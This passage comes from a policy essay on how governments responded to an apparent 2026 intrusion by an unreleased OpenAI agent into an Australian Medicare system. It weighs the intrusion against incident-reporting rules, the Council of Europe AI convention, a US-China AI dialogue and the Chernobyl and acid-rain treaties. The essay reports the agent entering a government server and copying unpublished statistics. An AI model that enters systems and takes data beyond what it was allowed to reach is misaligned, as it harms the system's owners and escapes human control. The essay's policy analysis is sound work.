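India responded with guidance, an advisory that its national computer emergency team, CERT-In, issued on 15 October. CERT-In had already required organisations since 2022 to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them and to keep their logs for 180 days. Keeping logs that long would have helped in a case like Australia's, where almost twelve weeks passed before the victim heard anything, but the six-hour deadline would not have, because it starts only when someone notices the incident.

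On 23 September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the briefing itself created no obligations. The United States could also veto any decision against American companies. Albanese revealed the Medicare breach the day after the briefing, so public anger over the breach cannot have led to it.

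Two days after the briefing, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, following a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to Axios, Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

Diplomats probably didn't arrange the channel in the single day after Albanese's announcement. The Hugging Face attack is a more plausible influence, along with wider worries about AI. If the attack did contribute, a mostly contained harm helped to start talks between governments, contrary to what the containment claim implies. As announced, though, the channel is a means of communication between two countries. It gives Australia no right to a warning if an American agent enters an Australian server again.

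### The convention that already existed

One AI treaty was available before the 2026 incidents, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Australia had taken part in the negotiations but did not sign then. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A year after it opened, it did not have enough ratifications.

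The convention is about how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies mainly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Members must also address the same risks from other private companies, but they can do so by applying the convention's obligations or by taking other measures. They don't have to apply the convention to national security activities, and it doesn't cover national defence.

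The convention probably does not cover the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI had not released the model, and the convention excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that copied patients' records might fall under that exception, but one that copied totals for skin medicines probably does not.

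One provision comes closer to what Australia lacked. Members are to exchange information, "as appropriate", about important effects of AI on human rights, including risks that arise in research. The exclusion for unreleased systems does not apply to this duty. But unlike the nuclear convention of 1986, the provision does not require immediate notice, and it does not define which incidents trigger the exchange. A government that heard from OpenAI on 12 August and told Australia in September could argue that it had complied with the AI convention.

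### Compared with Chernobyl and acid rain

By early December, more than five months had passed since the Medicare intrusion, but only ten weeks since the public learned of it. States adopted the two nuclear treaties five months after Chernobyl, which was unusually fast. Even at that pace, counting from when the public learned of the intrusion, a treaty would not come until late February 2027. The acid rain convention came twelve years after Odén's article. The lack of a treaty on agent intrusions is therefore not yet evidence against the spillover claim.

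The first steps can already be compared. Less than four weeks after Chernobyl, the IAEA's Board had asked experts to draft two agreements, whereas Australia had a list of domestic reforms almost seven weeks after Albanese's announcement. This is partly because the IAEA already had guidelines to build on and a board that could commission a treaty. AI has no such body. The common standards being developed for incident reporting could one day serve the same purpose as those guidelines, if a worse intrusion persuades governments to make them binding.

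The most important difference is probably the scale of the damage. Chernobyl's fallout contaminated food in many countries, while Australia lost control of some unpublished statistics and had to move a website. Harm this slight gives other governments little reason to spend years negotiating, and it hardly tests a claim about serious harm.

OpenAI's cooperation also matters, although its warning came far later than Moscow's. After reporting the breach, the company apologised, sent a senior executive to answer questions in Sydney and supported a reporting law. Australia can require OpenAI to report incidents because the company does business there, whereas Sweden had no such power over a Soviet power station. Australia can therefore get through national law much of what Sweden needed a treaty to obtain. This explanation would hold even if the damage had been greater.

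Australia also depends on the United States for its defence, which gives it a reason to blame a company rather than Washington. The government is willing to annoy American AI firms. CNA reports that it refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law when they train their models. But asking the American government to accept a binding duty is a larger step, and one case is not enough to tell whether the alliance, the company's cooperation or the small damage kept Australia from taking it.

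These explanations would be easier to tell apart if an agent entered an Australian system and its operator had no customers, staff or money in Australia. Australia's planned law would give the government little power over such an operator. Australia would need help from the operator's government, and it might have no established way to ask if that government was not an ally.
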